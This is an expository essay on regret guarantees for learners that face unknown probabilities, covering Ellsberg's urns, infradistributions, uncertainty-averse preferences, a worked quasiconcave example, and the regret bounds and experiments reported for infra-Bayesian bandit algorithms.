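# Regret guarantees for ambiguity-averse learners whose evaluations are quasiconcave but not concave

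## Evaluating payoffs when probabilities are unknown

A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a learner does, over many rounds of choice, than it would have done had it known from the start how its surroundings behave. Classical guarantees cover learners that rank options by expected payoff, which requires a probability for everything that affects the payoff. Infra-Bayesian learning theory, which grew out of AI alignment research, has guarantees for learners that lack some of those probabilities and judge an option by a worst-case expectation instead. Economists have separately characterised a wider family of decision makers who dislike unknown probabilities. No published theorem appears to settle whether regret guarantees hold for that whole family. The answer depends on a few properties that worst-case expectations have but that the evaluations of some decision makers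 in the wider family lack. An old betting problem can introduce most of these properties.

### A bet on an urn

Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the bettor doesn't know how many there are of each. The bettor names a colour and gets a ticket that pays 1 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people would rather hold a ticket on urn A than on urn B, whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can explain both preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two must add up to 1. Daniel Ellsberg proposed experiments of this kind in 1961. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) point out in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* that the paradox does not depend on the bettor's utility function or taste for risk. It arises because the bettor dislikes ambiguity,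 the absence of known odds.

Urn B has two states, red and black. A *payoff profile* lists an option's payoff in each state. The red ticket is (1, 0) and the black ticket is (0, 1). Payoffs are in units of utility, which already account for the bettor's attitude to ordinary risk, so a sure 1/2 is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 1 and 0. Mixing profiles averages their payoffs state by state, so half a red ticket and half a black ticket make (1/2, 1/2), which gives the same payoff whichever color is drawn.

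A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions that describes what the bettor knows. For a bettor who knows nothing about urn B, Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, suggests the convex hull of all possible compositions of the urn, which here means every probability of red from 0 to 1. If the supplier guarantees at least 30 balls of each colour, the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. *Maximin* choice picks the option with the highest minimum expected payoff over the credal set. Under this rule, with the guarantee in place, either ticket on urn B is worth 0.3 and either ticket on urn A is worth 0.5, so the bettor prefers urn A for both colours, which is the Ellsberg pattern.

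An *evaluation* is a function I that assigns a number to each payoff profile and never decreases when a payoff rises. Maximin is one example.

An evaluation I is *concave* if the value of a mixture of two profiles is at least the same mixture of their values, that is, if I(λφ + (1−λ)ψ) ≥ λI(φ) + (1−λ)I(ψ) for all profiles φ and ψ and every weight λ between 0 and 1. Maximin is concave because, under any one distribution, the expected payoff of the mixture is the mixture of the two profiles' expected payoffs, each of which is at least that profile's minimum expected payoff. In the ticket example, mixing raises the value from 0.3 for either full ticket to 0.5 for the hedged pair of half-tickets.

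An evaluation is *quasiconcave* if it values a mixture of two profiles at least as highly as the worse of the two. This is much weaker than concavity and amounts to a taste for hedging, or at least no dislike of it. Quasiconcavity depends only on how the evaluation ranks profiles, whereas concavity also depends on the numerical values. Cubing every maximin value, for example, preserves the ranking of options and therefore quasiconcavity, but not concavity. De Giorgi and Mahmoud note that a preference is convex (a mixture is never worse than its less preferred ingredient) exactly when the utility function that represents it is quasiconcave. They add that some convex preferences have no concave representation, so a change of scale cannot always restore concavity.

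### Infradistributions

The infra-Bayesian counterpart of a probability distribution is the *infradistribution*. In functional form, it is a rule h that assigns a number to each continuous payoff profile with payoffs between 0 and 1. (With finitely many states, every profile is continuous.) The rule must be monotone, concave and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where the arguments 0 and 1 are the profiles that pay those amounts in every state. An ordinary expectation meets all these conditions and is also linear. Infradistributions generalize probability distributions essentially by requiring only concavity instead of linearity.

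There is an equivalent description in terms of sets. Take pairs (m, b), where m is a measure on the states whose total mass need not be 1, and b is a sure amount of at least 0. A suitable set of such pairs defines an infradistribution by

h(φ) = inf over (m, b) of m(φ) + b,

where m(φ) is the integral of the payoffs against m. The converse also holds, and the reason is geometric. The graph of a concave function lies below its tangent planes, and the function is the lower envelope of those planes. Each plane is a linear function plus a constant. Monotonicity keeps the weights of the linear part from going negative, and h(0) = 0 keeps the constant from going negative. If one also puts into the set every pair that could join it without changing any minimum, the set and the functional determine each other completely. This is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality. The stronger property that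 many of the proofs want, a finite Lipschitz constant (a cap on how much h can change per unit of the largest change in any payoff), corresponds on the set side to a cap on the total mass of the pairs that matter.

When the pairs that matter all consist of a probability distribution with b = 0, the infradistribution is *crisp*, and it is maximin over a credal set. For a non-crisp example, take two states and h(φ) = min(3φ₁, φ₂), which comes from one pair with mass 3 on state 1 and another with mass 1 on state 2. An agent who holds 1/2 and may stake any amount z of it on state 2 at even odds faces the profile (1/2 − z, 1/2 + z), worth min(3/2 − 3z, 1/2 + z). The best stake is z = 1/4, with a value of 3/4. An agent with a crisp belief can always do best here by staking everything or nothing.

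The same h gives (0, 1/2) the value 0, but adding 1/4 to both payoffs raises the value to 3/4, three times the amount added. So infradistributions need not have *translation invariance*, the property that adding a sure amount k to every payoff raises the value by exactly k. They may also lack full *normalisation*, the property that a sure payoff k has value k, since the definition fixes only the values of sure payoffs 0 and 1. For instance, min(3φ₁, (φ₂ + 1)/2) is an infradistribution that values a sure 1/2 at 3/4.

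### Uncertainty-averse preferences

Economists asked which axioms a cautious person's choices obey. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the axioms for maximin in 1989. In *Uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011) characterised the widest class of interest here, which consists of preferences that are complete, transitive, convex and monotone.

The objects of choice are *acts*, which assign a consequence to each state. A consequence may itself be a lottery with known odds. In words, the axioms as Cerreia-Vioglio restates them are as follows. The decision maker can compare any two acts, the comparisons are transitive, and not all of them are ties. An act whose consequence is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Small changes in a mixture do not cause abrupt changes in preference. Ambiguity plays no part in acts that give the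 same consequence in every state, and the decision maker ranks these by expected utility. If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This last axiom, uncertainty aversion, makes the evaluation of acts quasiconcave.

A further, technical axiom provides consequences that are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Preferences satisfy the whole list exactly when they rank acts f by

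V(f) = inf over p of G(E_p[u(f)], p),

where u is a utility function, p ranges over all probability distributions on the states, and G meets conditions that follow shortly. (With these axioms the infimum is in fact a minimum.) For each candidate p the decision maker works out the expected utility of the act. G then converts that expected utility into a score that also reflects how seriously the decision maker takes p, and the lowest score counts. G has to be increasing in its first argument, and jointly quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in both. Its minimum over p, at expected utility t, has to equal t, which is what gives a sure payoff of t the value t. There is also a continuity condition on V as a whole. Given u, the function G is unique; how much of the numerical scale the ranking itself pins down is a separate matter.

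The reason for this form is easiest to see with two states, where each profile is a point in the plane. If I is quasiconcave, the points worth at least t form a convex region, so through any point on its boundary there is a straight line with the region on one side. Since higher payoffs are never worse, the line has non-negative weights, which can be rescaled to give the probabilities of the two states. A concave evaluation also has planes that touch its graph and so bound its values everywhere. A quasiconcave evaluation is only guaranteed lines that touch its level sets, and the probabilities may change from one level to the next in ways that no single family of planes can reproduce, so G is used to record those changes.

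Several familiar models drop out by choosing G. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, set out the smaller classes as a sequence of ever weaker independence axioms, where independence means that mixing two acts with a common third act leaves their ranking alone. Full independence gives expected utility with a single p. If the third act must be constant, but its value and its weight in the mixture may change freely, the result is maximin over a credal set C, for which G(t, p) is t when p lies in C and infinite otherwise. If the weight must stay the same and only the constant may change, the result is the class of *variational preferences*, with

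V(f) = min over p of E_p[u(f)] + c(p).

Here G(t, p) = t + c(p), where c is a convex penalty that is zero for at least one p. Such a decision maker can take some distributions more seriously than others without ruling any out.

A special case due to Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent sets c(p) to θ times the relative entropy of p with respect to a reference distribution q, which measures how far p is from q. With two equally likely states under q and θ = 1, the profile (1, 0) is worth about 0.380. Adding 1 to both payoffs gives (2, 1), worth about 1.380, as translation invariance requires. Doubling the payoffs of (1, 0) gives (2, 0), worth only about 0.566, whereas under maximin the value would also double.

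The 2011 class goes further, keeping independence only between constant acts. Källblad (2018), in *Risk- and ambiguity-averse portfolio optimization with quasiconcave utility functionals*, names *smooth ambiguity preferences* as a member that falls outside the variational class. A smooth decision maker puts a probability distribution μ on the candidate distributions p, applies an increasing concave function v to the expected utility under each, averages the results over μ, and applies the inverse of v to that average. Suppose urn B holds either 30 or 70 red balls, with equal chances, and v is the square root. The red ticket then has expected utility 0.3 or 0.7, and its value is ((√0.3 + √0.7)/2)², about 0.479. Adding a sure 1 to both payoffs raises the value by about 1.014, which is more than 1 because this bettor is less averse to ambiguity when better off.

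Källblad studies an investor with preferences from the wide class who trades in a financial market. An optimal strategy exists under fairly mild conditions, but the best value the investor can reach need not be concave or continuous as a function of starting wealth. An optimal strategy can therefore exist without the regularity that regret proofs often rely on.

Cerreia-Vioglio's account helps separate belief from attitude. The decision maker starts with a credal set C and a partial ranking, due to Truman Bewley, in which one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every p in C. This leaves many pairs of acts unranked. G completes the ranking, and different choices of G can complete it differently from the same information. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule treats all members of C alike, but the general form need not. A hypothesis in the wider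 class therefore specifies an attitude as well as which probabilities are possible.

### What translation invariance adds

Much of the literature on financial risk treats concavity and a taste for diversification as the same thing. De Giorgi and Mahmoud explain that this is possible because a translation-invariant risk measure (an evaluation with the sign reversed) is convex if and only if it is quasiconvex. The proof follows from the definitions in a few lines.

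An evaluation I that is quasiconcave and translation invariant is also concave. Suppose profiles φ and ψ have values a and b, with a ≥ b, and let λ be between 0 and 1. By translation invariance, adding the sure amount a − b to ψ raises its value to a. Quasiconcavity then implies that the mixture λφ + (1−λ)(ψ + a − b) is worth at least a. This mixture equals λφ + (1−λ)ψ plus the sure amount (1−λ)(a − b), so by translation invariance λφ + (1−λ)ψ is worth at least a − (1−λ)(a − b) = λa + (1−λ)b, as concavity requires.

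The argument requires shifting a profile up by a − b, which may be impossible if payoffs cannot exceed 1. In that case, one first applies the argument to profiles that are close together and strictly inside the payoff range. Monotonicity and translation invariance keep their values close, so the shift is small and the shifted profile stays inside the range. A continuous function that is concave along every short stretch of a line segment is concave along the whole segment, and continuity extends the result to the edges of the range.

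Any evaluation that is quasiconcave but not concave must violate translation invariance. The converse is false, because some evaluations that are concave in the payoffs also violate it. One example is the infradistribution min(3φ₁, φ₂). Another is the square-root bettor's evaluation, which is (r + s)/4 + √(rs)/2 when the two candidate compositions give expected utilities r and s.

De Giorgi and Mahmoud interpret translation invariance as treating the riskless asset as perfectly liquid, so that a sure unit is always worth one unit, whatever the starting position. Quasiconcavity still favours diversification but does not require this idealisation. The idealisation matters a good deal for regret, which is a difference between two values, because a difference of 0.1 should ideally mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

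### A running example

It helps to have one evaluation outside the concave class that is simple enough to work out by hand. The following example does not come from the literature, and everything about it below follows from its formula. There are two states, with payoffs x and y between 0 and 1, and

I(x, y) = (x + y) / (2 + |x − y|).

The numerator rewards high payoffs. The denominator penalises a gap between them, which is exposure to not knowing which state will occur.

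*Normalised.* If x = y = k, the value is 2k/2 = k.

The function I is monotone. By symmetry, we only need to check x ≥ y, where I = (x + y)/(2 + x − y). The derivative with respect to x is (2 − 2y)/(2 + x − y)², which is never negative because y is at most 1. The derivative with respect to y is (2 + 2x)/(2 + x − y)², which is positive.

The evaluation I is quasiconcave. For any level t between 0 and 1, multiplying out shows that I(x, y) ≥ t exactly when x + y − t|x − y| ≥ 2t. The left-hand side is concave in (x, y), so the profiles that satisfy the inequality form a convex set. This means that if two profiles are both worth at least t, so is every mixture of them.

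The same inequality has a reading in terms of probabilities. Since |x − y| is the larger of x − y and y − x, the inequality amounts to two linear ones. Divided by 2, they are

((1−t)/2)·x + ((1+t)/2)·y ≥ t and ((1+t)/2)·x + ((1−t)/2)·y ≥ t.

Each left-hand side is an expected payoff, where state 1 has probability (1−t)/2 in one and (1+t)/2 in the other. Expected payoff is linear in the probability, so if it is at least t at both ends of an interval, it is at least t in between. A profile is therefore worth at least t exactly when its worst expected payoff is at least t over all state-1 probabilities from (1−t)/2 to (1+t)/2. At level t, the agent thus applies maximin to a credal set that depends on t. This set shrinks to even odds as t approaches 0 and expands to include every probability as t approaches 1. The agent becomes more cautious as t rises, whereas the square-root bettor becomes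 less cautious.

A single formula in the economists' form collects all the levels. Writing p for the probability of state 1,

I(x, y) = min over p of max(px + (1−p)y, |2p − 1|),

so that G(t, p) = max(t, |2p − 1|) does the job. To check it, let t be the value of the profile. Inside the interval for level t the expected payoff is at least t, outside it |2p − 1| exceeds t, and at one of the two ends both quantities equal t. This G is finite for every p, so the agent rules nothing out, and it gives probabilities near 1/2 the most influence. Other choices of G would serve as well, because payoffs here are bounded. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found the same looseness in their 2014 paper for the penalty c of variational preferences when utilities are bounded.

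*Not concave.* Three values are enough to show it.

| Profile | Value | State-1 probabilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| (3/4, 1/4), midway between them | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The midpoint is worth 0.4, which is less than the average of the first two values (about 0.417) but more than the worse of the two, as quasiconcavity requires. The shortfall arises because the credal set changes with the value. An agent with the fixed interval from 1/3 to 2/3 would also value the first two profiles at 0.5 and 1/3, but it would value the midpoint at exactly their average. In the example, the interval widens as the value rises from 1/3 to 0.4, and the extra caution lowers the midpoint's value by about 0.017.

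The evaluation I is not concave even though G, here max(t, |2p − 1|), is convex in the probability p. Källblad remarks that this convexity is necessary for a concave evaluation but not sufficient. Translation invariance also fails, as the proof above shows it must. Adding k to both payoffs raises the value by 2k/(2 + |x − y|), which is less than k whenever the payoffs differ. The example is otherwise well behaved, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

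A *hypothesis* assigns an evaluation to each action or policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. In the infra-Bayesian case, this evaluation is given by a credal set or a more general infradistribution. The learner does not know which hypothesis is true. Informally, its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy it could have chosen had it known the true hypothesis, with both evaluated by that hypothesis.

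Suppose the true hypothesis evaluates options as in the running example, and one action yields (1/2, 1/2) while another yields (1, 0). An informed learner would choose the first action, which is worth 0.5. A learner that always takes the second has a regret of 1/6, about 0.167. A learner that tosses a fair coin between the two gets the midpoint profile (3/4, 1/4) and has a regret of 0.1, which exceeds 0.083, the average of the two actions' regrets of 0 and 1/6. Under a concave evaluation, the regret of a mixture never exceeds this average, so a proof can bound the regret of each action and then average the bounds. That step fails in this example, even though it has only two states and two actions.

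## The regret bounds proved for infra-Bayesian learners

The regret bounds concern a repeated game that generalises the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees what it yields. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the credal-set version, which later papers call the *robust bandit*.

### The game, round by round

The learner is given the set of arms, the set of possible outcomes, the number of rounds T and the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y. It is also given a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. Before play starts, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from this class and keeps it secret from the learner.

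1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary sees x and picks a distribution from h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y).

The adversary may pick a different distribution every time, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Write v_h(x) for the lowest expected reward of arm x over h(x), V_h for the highest such value over all arms, and v* and V* for the same quantities under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

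R_T = T·V* − E[total reward].

The benchmark V* is the maximin value, since no learner can guarantee more against a worst-case adversary. A useful bound grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Suppose one arm is a red ticket on urn B, where the supplier guarantees between 30 and 70 red balls but may change the mix between rounds. Another arm wins with a fixed chance of 0.45. The ticket guarantees only 0.3, so V* is 0.45. A learner that holds the ticket for 100 rounds has a regret of 45 − 30 = 15 if the supplier always leaves 30 red balls, and of 45 − 70 = −25 if the supplier always leaves 70. A regret bound has to cover the first case, and a more lenient adversary only lowers the regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that when an environment is consistent with several hypotheses, a learner with low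 regret under every hypothesis earns at least about as much as the most favourable of those hypotheses guarantees.

All the regret theorems below assume crisp hypotheses (credal sets alone), and step 2 of the game depends on that assumption. In the running example from the previous section, the credal set changes with the value of the profile being evaluated, so there is no fixed set for an adversary to pick from.

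Algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve regret of order √T, with a factor that grows with the number of arms, so the game needs no new theory if the number of arms is finite and small. The problem is harder with very many or infinitely many arms, because the learner then needs the credal set to depend on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The unknown constants, such as the total number of trips, make up the hypothesis, and the adversary controls the split. A classical stochastic bandit would need a stable distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights, and an adversarial linear bandit would need the reward to vary linearly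 with the setting. Neither condition holds here, but the set of possible distributions still depends on the setting in a regular way.

### Optimism and the angle of the constraints

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, builds on UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the standard method for classical bandits. UCB gives each arm a score, the average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often, and plays the arm with the highest score. That arm is either the best one or has a score that is too optimistic, in which case playing it lowers the score, so the learner cannot make this mistake too many times.

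With credal sets, the learner is optimistic about guaranteed reward. Among the hypotheses consistent with the data, it adopts the one with the highest maximin value. If rewards reach that value, the learner has no regret. If they fall short, the outcomes must have departed from what the hypothesis allows, and the learner can use this as evidence against the hypothesis.

To make this work, Kosoy restricts the credal sets. A distribution belongs to h(x) if and only if its mean outcome lies in K(x), a set of outcomes defined by linear equations. The traffic example meets this condition because its hypotheses fix the expected number of trips on one road and the expected sum on two others. The condition excludes inequalities, and Kosoy reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses put an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. If the learner observed only its reward, each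 hypothesis would have to either fix an arm's mean reward or leave it completely open, which is why outcomes in this game usually carry more information than the reward.

The bound depends on two geometric parameters, R and sine. R is a generalised form of the condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors in its inputs. Sine measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations cut the boundary of the outcome set. Suppose the outcome set is a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis confines the mean outcome to a horizontal line. If the line passes through the centre, raising it by 0.01 moves the ends of the feasible segment by about 0.01. If the line is at height 0.99, the same change shrinks the segment to a point and moves its ends by about 0.14. A small error in the hypothesis therefore causes a large error in the worst case when the line is nearly tangent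 to the disc.

As Appel and Kosoy restate it, the resulting regret bound is

Õ(Z²·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(W·T)),

where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers of arms and outcomes do not appear. Kosoy also proves lower bounds in special cases, which show that a general bound cannot do without parameters of this kind. In favourable cases, where a definite gap separates the best option from the rest, the regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

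### Learning as estimation

IUCB handles one family of hypothesis classes. Appel and Kosoy ask, for any class, whether a learner can achieve low regret on it. They adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for hypotheses that assign a single distribution to each arm. The coefficient measures the worst-case reward a learner must give up per round when its observations barely distinguish the hypotheses.

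The definition uses the squared Hellinger distance D² between predictions. This is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance from a forecast to a credal set is the distance to the set's nearest member. If a hypothesis allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 is at distance zero because the hypothesis allows it. A forecast of 0.8 is at a squared distance of about 0.0067 from the nearest member, 0.7.

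Let ĥ be the learner's current forecast, which gives a distribution over outcomes for each arm. The *fuzzy* decision-estimation coefficient is

dec_ε(ĥ) = min over p of max over μ of E[V_h − v_ĥ(x)], subject to E[D²(ĥ(x) → h(x))] ≤ ε².

The learner chooses p, a distribution over arms, and an opponent then chooses μ, which puts weights on hypotheses that add up to at most 1. Both expectations average over x drawn from p and h weighted by μ. The constraint confines the opponent to hypotheses that the forecast nearly matches. The learner needs arms that do well under those hypotheses, because it will see nothing surprising, but it may earn less under others, where it will learn something. "Fuzzy" refers to the weights. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still receive weight 1/2 and count for half its regret, whereas a sharp cutoff would ignore it and leave the learner without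 a guarantee under that hypothesis. For a class of hypotheses, dec_ε is the largest value over all forecasts.

The algorithm, called E2D ("Estimations to Decisions"), gets a forecast from an estimator each round, finds the p that attains the minimum, draws an arm from it and shows the outcome to the estimator. It also drops hypotheses whose accumulated distance from past forecasts has grown too large. For every true hypothesis, its regret satisfies

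REG ≤ 2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The bound follows from splitting each round's shortfall into two parts. The first is the gap between V* and the reward that the forecast predicts for the chosen arm, and the term 2T·dec_ε bounds its total. The tolerance ε in that term depends on β, a cap on the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true credal sets over all rounds. The second is the gap between the predicted reward and the true expected reward, and α caps its total. The caps α and β may fail with a small probability δ, which adds 2Tδ to the bound.

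In classical problems an accurate forecast cannot stay too optimistic for long, but with credal sets it can. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, in an environment that keeps returning a reward of 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the guarantee, so its measured inaccuracy is zero, even though it overstates the reward by 0.1 every round. The estimator therefore has to control α separately from β.

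The estimator does this by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the forecast sets the odds. After each outcome, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by a factor that depends on how its hypothesis and the forecast disagreed. In the urn example, if the forecast for red is 0.8 and a hypothesis allows at most 0.7, the factor is about 0.942 if the ball is red and about 1.231 if it is black. The average factor is exactly 1 if the forecast is right, but at least 1.029 under every probability that the hypothesis allows. So the bettor for a true hypothesis gains wealth on average whenever the forecast disagrees with it. The estimator chooses its forecast so that total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. Since no bettor's wealth can exceed that total, there is a limit to how often and how far the forecast can disagree with a true hypothesis.

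The proof of that guarantee requires the credal set to be convex. Convexity ensures that no member of the set lies beyond the one nearest to the forecast, in the direction of the forecast. It then follows from the update rule that the average factor is at least 1 + 2D² under every member. Without convexity, a distribution on the far side of a gap in the set could make a true hypothesis lose money.

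A *pessimistic bettor* takes care of α. It bets that rewards will be lower than the forecast predicts, and its wealth grows in proportion to the difference between the predicted reward and the actual one. A market that kept overstating rewards would hand this bettor all the wealth and more. (One further bettor, for the uniform distribution, only prevents division by zero.) With finitely many hypotheses, say n of them, the estimator achieves

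β ≤ ln(2n/δ) and α ≤ √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

where the bound on α holds in the limit as the uniform bettor's starting wealth goes to zero.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, β is at most about 12.2 and α is at most about 470. The last term, 2Tδ, is 200. The tolerance ε is about 0.035. The remaining term is 20,000 times the coefficient at that tolerance, so whether the whole bound is useful depends on the difficulty of the class.

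For infinite classes, the estimator uses a finite set of hypotheses that comes close to every member, and widens each credal set slightly to cover its neighbours. Appel and Kosoy then determine which classes allow regret of order T^c for some c < 1. E2D achieves such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, but no algorithm can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. The exact rates remain open, since for a coefficient proportional to √ε the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

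For robust linear bandits, the setting of IUCB, the method gives

Õ(Z·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(W·T)),

which replaces Z² by Z and matches the linear dependence on dimension in the classical case.

The other application has several steps per round. A *robust Markov decision process* moves between states, and its credal set for the next state and reward depends on the current state and action. For T episodes of L steps each, with m states and n actions, earlier work aimed at multi-agent learning had a bound of Õ(L²·(mnT²)^(1/3)). Appel and Kosoy obtain Õ(L·√(m³nT)), assuming that the total reward available in an episode is about 1. This assumption accounts for the extra factor of L in the earlier bound. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the extra factor of L, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds m⁷n, which is 40 million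 episodes for ten states and four actions.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Neither work shows how to run its algorithm in reasonable computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, do so for a special case. The arms form a ball in one Euclidean space, the outcomes form a ball in another, and the reward is linear, r(x, y) = a·x + b·y. A hypothesis consists of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, that the mean outcome y must satisfy when the learner plays x. The matrix C is the same for every arm.

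A condition with a cutoff S between 0 and 1 serves the same purpose as the sine. For any point that satisfies the equations but lies outside the outcome ball, the distance to the ball must be at least S times the distance to K(x), the set of feasible mean outcomes. In the disc example, S is 1 for the line through the centre and about 0.14 for the line at height 0.99.

Kosoy and Pathak combine an arm and an outcome into one vector w = (1, x, y). The equations hold exactly when w lies in a linear subspace 𝓛, so learning the hypothesis means learning 𝓛. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that starts thin, and stretches it as evidence comes in. It cannot simply add each direction it observes, because outcomes are noisy.

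In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner plays one arm throughout each block of n rounds. For every arm, the ellipsoid gives a provisional set of feasible mean outcomes. If the set is empty for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its provisional set. These worst-case rewards are optimistic because the sets leave out many of the adversary's options. At the end of the block, the learner averages the outcomes and, if the average falls outside the ellipsoid, stretches the ellipsoid towards it.

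To bound the regret, one has to know how much reward an error about 𝓛 can cost. Lemma 6 supplies the answer. For every arm x and outcome y,

r(x, y) ≥ v*(x) − G·dist(w, 𝓛), where G = √3·(1 + 1/S)·‖b‖,

after rescaling both balls to radius 1. An outcome that nearly satisfies the true equations cannot pay much less than the true worst case. The proof moves y to a feasible outcome and keeps track of the distance. Let p be the nearest point to y that satisfies the equations, whether or not p lies in the ball. The distance from y to p is at most √3 times the distance from w to 𝓛. Since y is in the ball, p is no farther from the ball than from y, so by the cutoff condition the distance from p to K(x) is at most 1/S times the distance from p to y. Going from y to K(x) by way of p therefore takes at most (1 + 1/S) times the distance from y to p. Each unit of movement changes the reward by at most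 ‖b‖, the length of the vector b, and the inequality follows. For the two lines in the disc, G comes to about 3.5‖b‖ and 14‖b‖.

Kosoy and Pathak describe the lemma as a consequence of the linearity of the reward, but the last step of the proof uses only a Lipschitz condition, namely that the reward changes by at most ‖b‖ per unit of distance.

Averaging over n rounds leaves noise of order 1/√n, so the ellipsoid stays within about that distance of 𝓛. In a block that does not stretch the ellipsoid, Lemma 6 then limits the average shortfall to order 1/√n per round. A block that does stretch it can add as much as n times the range of the reward to the regret, but each stretch more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, so only about log n blocks do this. The total regret is therefore of order n·log n + T/√n. With n near T^(2/3), it grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic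 factors.

Waiting for the end of a block wastes rounds when the evidence is already clear. The improved learner scores an arm by

the minimum over all outcomes y of r(x, y) + λ·e(x, y),

where e is the squared distance of w from the centre of the ellipsoid, on a scale that makes it 1 on the surface. Outcomes outside the ellipsoid now count, at a price that λ sets. By Lemma 6, v*(x) − r(x, y) is at most c√e for some c that grows only logarithmically with T, and c√e is never more than λe + c²/(4λ). So the score of every arm is at least v*(x) − c²/(4λ), and the highest score is at least V* − c²/(4λ). For the arm with the highest score and any outcome y, this gives

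V* − r(x, y) ≤ λ·e(x, y) + c²/(4λ).

Applying the inequality to the average outcome after n rounds of a block, then multiplying by n, bounds the block's regret so far. The learner can compute n·e, and it ends the block as soon as n·e reaches 1. Each block then adds about λ to the regret, there are about log T blocks, and the other term adds about T/λ in all. Setting λ near √T gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. No learner can improve on √T except in the logarithmic factors, because the game includes classical linear bandits, which have a known lower bound of order √T.

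The remaining difficulty is finding the arm with the highest score, which is a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The problem then becomes a quadratic program with a small, fixed number of constraints, which a known algorithm can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time. They credit an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, with using their notes to improve the rate from T^(2/3) to √T. They also say that language models drafted the appendix proofs, which they revised over several rounds. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

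Small changes to the setting make learning intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, a polynomial-time learner with a regret bound of the required form would also solve NP-hard problems. The same holds if the arms fill a cube, or if the matrix C may vary with the arm. In each case, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, but one could find it by simulating such a learner against worst-case outcomes and picking one of its arms at random. The simplex case matters most in practice, because the distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a class in which the best arm is obvious once the hypothesis is known, but a learner with low regret would have to find a clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another) of a given size in an arbitrary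 graph, which is NP-hard.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores an infradistribution as a finite list of pairs, each containing a measure and a sure amount, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the list. It can average over some uncertainties with prior weights and take the worst case over others. With only one pair in the list, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

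In one test, arm 1 wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of winning. A Bayesian agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1 and may have only a 0.3 chance. As the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the test shows how much a bad prior can reduce an agent's chance of winning. The test involves no learning, and neither does their test on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. In the Newcomb test, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it chooses the best policy at every level of accuracy.

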